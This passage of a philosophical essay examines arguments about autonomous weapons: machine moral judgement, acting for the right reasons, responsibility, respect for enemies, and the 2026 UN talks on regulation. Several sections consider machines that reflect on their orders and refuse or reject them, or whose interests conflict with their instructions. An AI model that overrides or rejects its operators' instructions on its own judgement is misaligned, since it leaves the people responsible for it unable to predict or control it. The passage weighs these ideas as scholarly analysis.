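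Some have argued that people in the tribal areas of Pakistan preferred American drones to the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Sparrow answers that a choice between two threats isn't real consent, especially when neither the war nor the threat is the villagers' doing. He is right that their preference doesn't give anyone permission to endanger them, but it may still be a reason to pick the less dangerous option. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, also noted that supporters of these weapons had argued from consequences. Simpson and Müller based their own defense on the principles of just war theory, which don't let benefits to some people simply cancel out wrongs to others.

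### Can a reliable machine lack moral judgement?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that engineers couldn't overcome. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that they considered earlier objections contingent, because those objections concerned shortcomings that later machines might not have.

Their argument about judgement begins from McDowell's claim that what a good person knows can't be written down as a set of rules. They note that someone could hold a similar view without sharing McDowell's view of virtue. John Stuart Mill, who judged actions by their consequences, also said that no rule of conduct could be free of exceptions.

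Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument counts against Arkin's governor but, like McDowell's, it is weaker against a machine that learns from examples. It therefore depends more on how engineers build machines than the three philosophers wanted.

Sparrow takes the objection further by calling ethics "a realm of meanings". To tell murder from other killings, a machine would have to apply ideas such as intention, legitimacy and justice. He thinks that even rules that separated the two perfectly wouldn't capture why murder is a great evil, which people grasp through a whole network of moral and emotional responses. He may well be right about what it takes to understand murder, but a machine might avoid committing murder without that understanding.

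A machine could also ask a person whenever it is unsure, but Sparrow objects that recognising a difficult moral question takes the same kind of judgement as answering it. The gun at the checkpoint, for example, correctly identified the man as a combatant with 97% certainty, so a rule to ask when unsure would not have applied. A designer could make it ask for help whenever a scene looked unlike its training data, which needs no moral judgement. But this check might miss a man with his rifle reversed, because he looks much like any other man with a rifle.

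A machine could still do better than soldiers overall. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins divide the mistakes that lead to wrongful killings into three kinds. The table's examples of the camera and the late reaction are based on theirs.

| Kind of mistake | What goes wrong | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Someone gets the facts wrong | Taking a camera for a rifle |
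| Moral | Someone knows the facts but misjudges what they call for | Seeing that the man is surrendering, and shooting him because prisoners are a nuisance |
| Practical | Someone judges correctly but fails to act on it | Deciding to hold fire a moment too late |

Machines may make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than tired people do, and that alone could give them a better record. So a good record doesn't prove moral understanding, and it might not carry over from one war to another. Most errors in a fast battle between aircraft are probably about facts and timing, while in an occupied village the facts may be plain and the difficulty may be deciding what one ought to do.

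Sparrow accepts something close to this. He thinks that machines might identify tanks, aircraft or warships more reliably than people do in a limited area, and that the arguments about mistakes don't rule out such uses. Targets that are no longer fighting remain a problem. A ship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, may look the same on radar as one about to fire. Someone who understands what sailors do on a sinking ship may be able to tell the two apart without having seen such a case before. Understanding would be useful here because it would make identification more reliable, and anything else that made it equally reliable would be as good.

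Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, doubt that anyone will easily find a substitute for understanding. If a machine isn't conscious, it will plausibly lack abilities such as empathy that people rely on for moral decisions. If it is conscious, this is less of a worry, but the machine may have moral standing, in which case its makers have created someone to serve them. In both cases, Jenkins and Purves expect it to be seriously difficult to program the machine to make moral decisions reliably.

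Semler's doubts about whether moral understanding needs feeling apply to the claim about unconscious machines. The claim about conscious machines combines the problem of wronging them with the problem of their reliability. Making a conscious machine fight our wars might be a grave wrong to it, but it could presumably still fight reliably, as many conscripts have. It would become unreliable if its interests conflicted with its orders, a problem armies already have with human soldiers.

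### The right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would object to a machine killing people even if it never made a moral mistake. Writers on just war since Augustine have cared about why people fight as well as what they do, and the three philosophers apply this concern to each decision to kill. They argue that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. They conclude that a machine, lacking these, can't kill for the right reasons.

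They support this by describing an imaginary soldier, in a passage Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier is a sociopath. He gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he doesn't see the fact that something would hurt them as a reason to avoid doing it. He joins up to defend his country against an invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and always keeps to the laws of war. Anyone troubled by sending this man to fight, they say, should be equally troubled by sending a machine.

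A second soldier in the same unit might hate the enemy's race and enjoy killing its members, but shoot only the people the law permits him to shoot because he is afraid of prison. If reasons matter as much as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think, he is worse than the sociopath, and a machine would be an improvement on him. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for good reasons can't act for bad ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern for motives would favour the machines. The objection therefore depends on what soldiers are like, although it was meant to hold however good machines became.

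The case of the second soldier also raises a doubt about what motives show. If his officer found out why he fired at an armed attacker, she would be disgusted and would probably take him off the front line, largely because she feared what he might do next. She wouldn't charge him with a crime for the shot itself. Readers are supposed to assume that the sociopath in the story will always keep to the rules, but their unease may come from not quite believing it.

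Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that people do care why a police officer fired, even when the shot was justified. They add that an army that knows a few sociopaths will get through its recruiting is different from one that sets out to recruit thousands of them. The second point is persuasive, but it is less clear whether deliberately recruiting sociopaths would be wrong because of the soldiers' reasons for acting or because no sensible army would trust them.

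Self-driving cars are a harder test because, like autonomous weapons, they can make life-and-death decisions without having reasons. Dombrovszki thinks that philosophers apply a double standard. They hope cars will overcome human error, which causes over 90% of traffic accidents, but many assume that weapons will never be able to tell a soldier from a civilian. He doubts that this is any harder than understanding a police officer's hand signals, which a car has to do. But he underrates the fact that most people in traffic want others to know what they are about to do, while a fighter out of uniform may gain a lot from looking like a civilian.

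His comparison works better against the argument about reasons. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it swerves away from five pedestrians and kills a sixth. The victim's family might ask whether the car should have swerved, or whether the manufacturer had saved money on the brakes. It would be odd if their main complaint were that the car had no moral reason for what it did.

Nobody builds cars in order to kill. Pedestrians also arguably gain from safer roads and have some say in which cars to allow, while an enemy soldier has no say in the weapons his opponents choose. These differences may justify treating cars and weapons differently. But they concern purpose and consent, so they don't support the claim that a machine must act for the right reasons.

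Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection. That may be why so many people accept driverless cars. If Arkin's prediction came true, the same might hold for autonomous weapons. The argument therefore gives a reason against using such machines, but it is difficult to say how strong that reason is.

### Whom to blame

Understanding is more plausibly necessary for praise and blame. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins mention a little boy who doesn't hit his brother only because he fears the consequences for himself. His parents may praise him for obedience, but hardly for moral maturity. A gun that doesn't fire at a surrendering man because a rule blocks the shot deserves even less credit, and any credit there is goes to whoever wrote the rule.

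Blame can also change behaviour. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that since military robots are certain to make mistakes, engineers should want them to respond appropriately when people blame them. Arkin's helicopter does this in a small way, because an operator's criticism raises its score. That feature is sensible, but it only makes the helicopter correctable, and people are still responsible for the harm it does.

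The more urgent question is who is responsible for a wrongful death if the machine can't be. In an earlier paper, "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow argued that it might be nobody, because a sufficiently independent machine would make choices for which neither its programmer nor its commander could fairly be held responsible, and the machine couldn't be responsible for them either. He concluded that it would be wrong to fight with such machines. Skerker and colleagues reply that if a machine never made a mistake, it would be hard to see why it mattered that nobody could be blamed for one. This is a fair point about a machine that never errs, but no real weapon will be so reliable.

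Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously if nobody oversees its decisions, though its program still sets the limits within which it decides. Bellaby thinks its operators remain responsible for what it does. But if enough machine learning separates them from its decisions, they may be unable to control or predict it, so they have to take the blame for decisions they didn't really make. A machine with autonomy could reflect on its instructions and reject them. It might then be responsible for itself, but it would also be too unpredictable to use as a weapon.

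Someone could object that soldiers are unpredictable in just this way, and that armies rightly expect them to refuse criminal orders. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson even had his crew aim their guns at fellow American soldiers. Commanders accept this risk partly because they have lived among people all their lives and can usually guess what will make a soldier refuse. They would find it much harder to guess what a reflective machine might object to, at least at first.

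A designer might compromise by letting the machine refuse to fire but never choose a target outside its orders. Most refusals would do little harm, but one at the wrong moment could get the soldiers relying on the machine killed. Such a machine could have refused to take part in the My Lai massacre, but it couldn't have fired on American soldiers to protect the villagers, as Hugh Thompson was prepared to do.

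### What soldiers owe their enemies

Sparrow's own objection to autonomous weapons would apply even if they made no mistakes. He takes it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even in war, when we intentionally do something to another person, we must direct it at him as a person. A soldier who decides that a man is a combatant, and not a civilian with a right to be left alone, has at least considered him as a person, but if a machine makes the decision, nobody has. Sparrow finds it profoundly disrespectful for a man to die without anyone having decided that he, rather than someone else, should be the target.

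Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument. Unless the machine is a moral agent, it may be better to think of it as a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the enemy and the officer who sent it. The officer doesn't know whom it will kill, but someone who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away usually doesn't know either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why this one isn't. Sparrow points out, however, that people who praise a weapon for making complex decisions on its own can't comfortably call it only a tool.

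Sparrow therefore appeals to convention instead. What counts as mutilating a corpse varies between societies, and a dead man suffers nothing, but it is still wrong to treat his body in a way that one's own society regards as contemptuous. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone shows a similar contempt, because it treats him "like vermin". As evidence that people see it this way, he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people.

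He concedes that this makes the case weaker than many critics would like. If the disrespect depends on shared attitudes, it could disappear as people got used to the weapons. The machine's lack of understanding also matters only indirectly in this version of the argument, as one of the things people find insulting. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins add that other weapons with an evil reputation, such as poison gas and napalm, cause pointless suffering, which a robot with an ordinary gun does not. A machine that was better than human soldiers at sparing those who had surrendered would seem more respectful than the soldiers.

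They agree that killing by machine is disrespectful, but they explain this by what combatants owe one another. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and this sometimes means giving up a claim. A tourist, for instance, can't complain when foreign police lawfully give her orders. Someone who joins an army gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who keep to the rules, and those soldiers give up the same claim against him. He doesn't give it up to everyone, so an enemy civilian who shot him would still wrong him.

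People can give up such claims only to someone who can have duties in return, and whoever receives the resulting permission can't pass it on freely. A client lets her accountant see her financial papers, but he may not send them to another firm. An executive can't hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. In the same way, the authors argue, an officer may attack enemy soldiers but may not pass this permission to a machine. To have duties, the machine would have to appreciate the value of human life, which they think requires knowing that one will die and caring about one's own plans. So, on their view, even a machine that fired only at lawful targets would wrong everyone it fired at.

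This gives understanding a role that no safety record could replace, but several parts of the argument are open to question. Its account of how one comes to value life is no easier to prove than Véliz's similar claim that only someone who has felt pain can understand inflicting it. The paper also accepts that a simple weapon is just a means by which a person kills, so its objection would apply to a careful machine that spared the wounded but not to a crude mine. Nobody actually agrees to any of this on enlisting, and the paper says only that we can think of soldiers as having accepted rules that benefit both sides. If machines really did spare more wounded and surrendering men than soldiers do, both sides might benefit from a rule that allowed such machines.

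The authors set aside conscripts, who never chose to join, and they don't claim to have an argument that would convert sceptics. They want to explain why so many people find death by robot grotesque. One of the three authors admits to finding it no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### What governments have been asked to accept

Some of these arguments appear in the positions governments and campaigners took before and during the Geneva conference of November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people, and restricts the others. Better technology could in time make the ban on unpredictable weapons unnecessary, but it need not affect the ban on targeting people if the reason for that ban is what we owe them. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)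 reports that the Pope and the UN Secretary-General also support binding rules.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The American position has long been open to interpretation. Sparrow notes that some commentators took the Pentagon's 2012 directive to forbid autonomous weapons from killing people, while another saw it as a policy of pursuing these weapons at full speed.

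The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. InfoCom reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the procedure, and that negotiators later argued over a few words until after four in the morning. Under the two-year mandate they agreed on, the expert group is to recommend whether the new instrument should be binding. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Some observers now suggest making a treaty outside the convention. It wouldn't need everyone's consent, but the governments that oppose binding rules could refuse to join.
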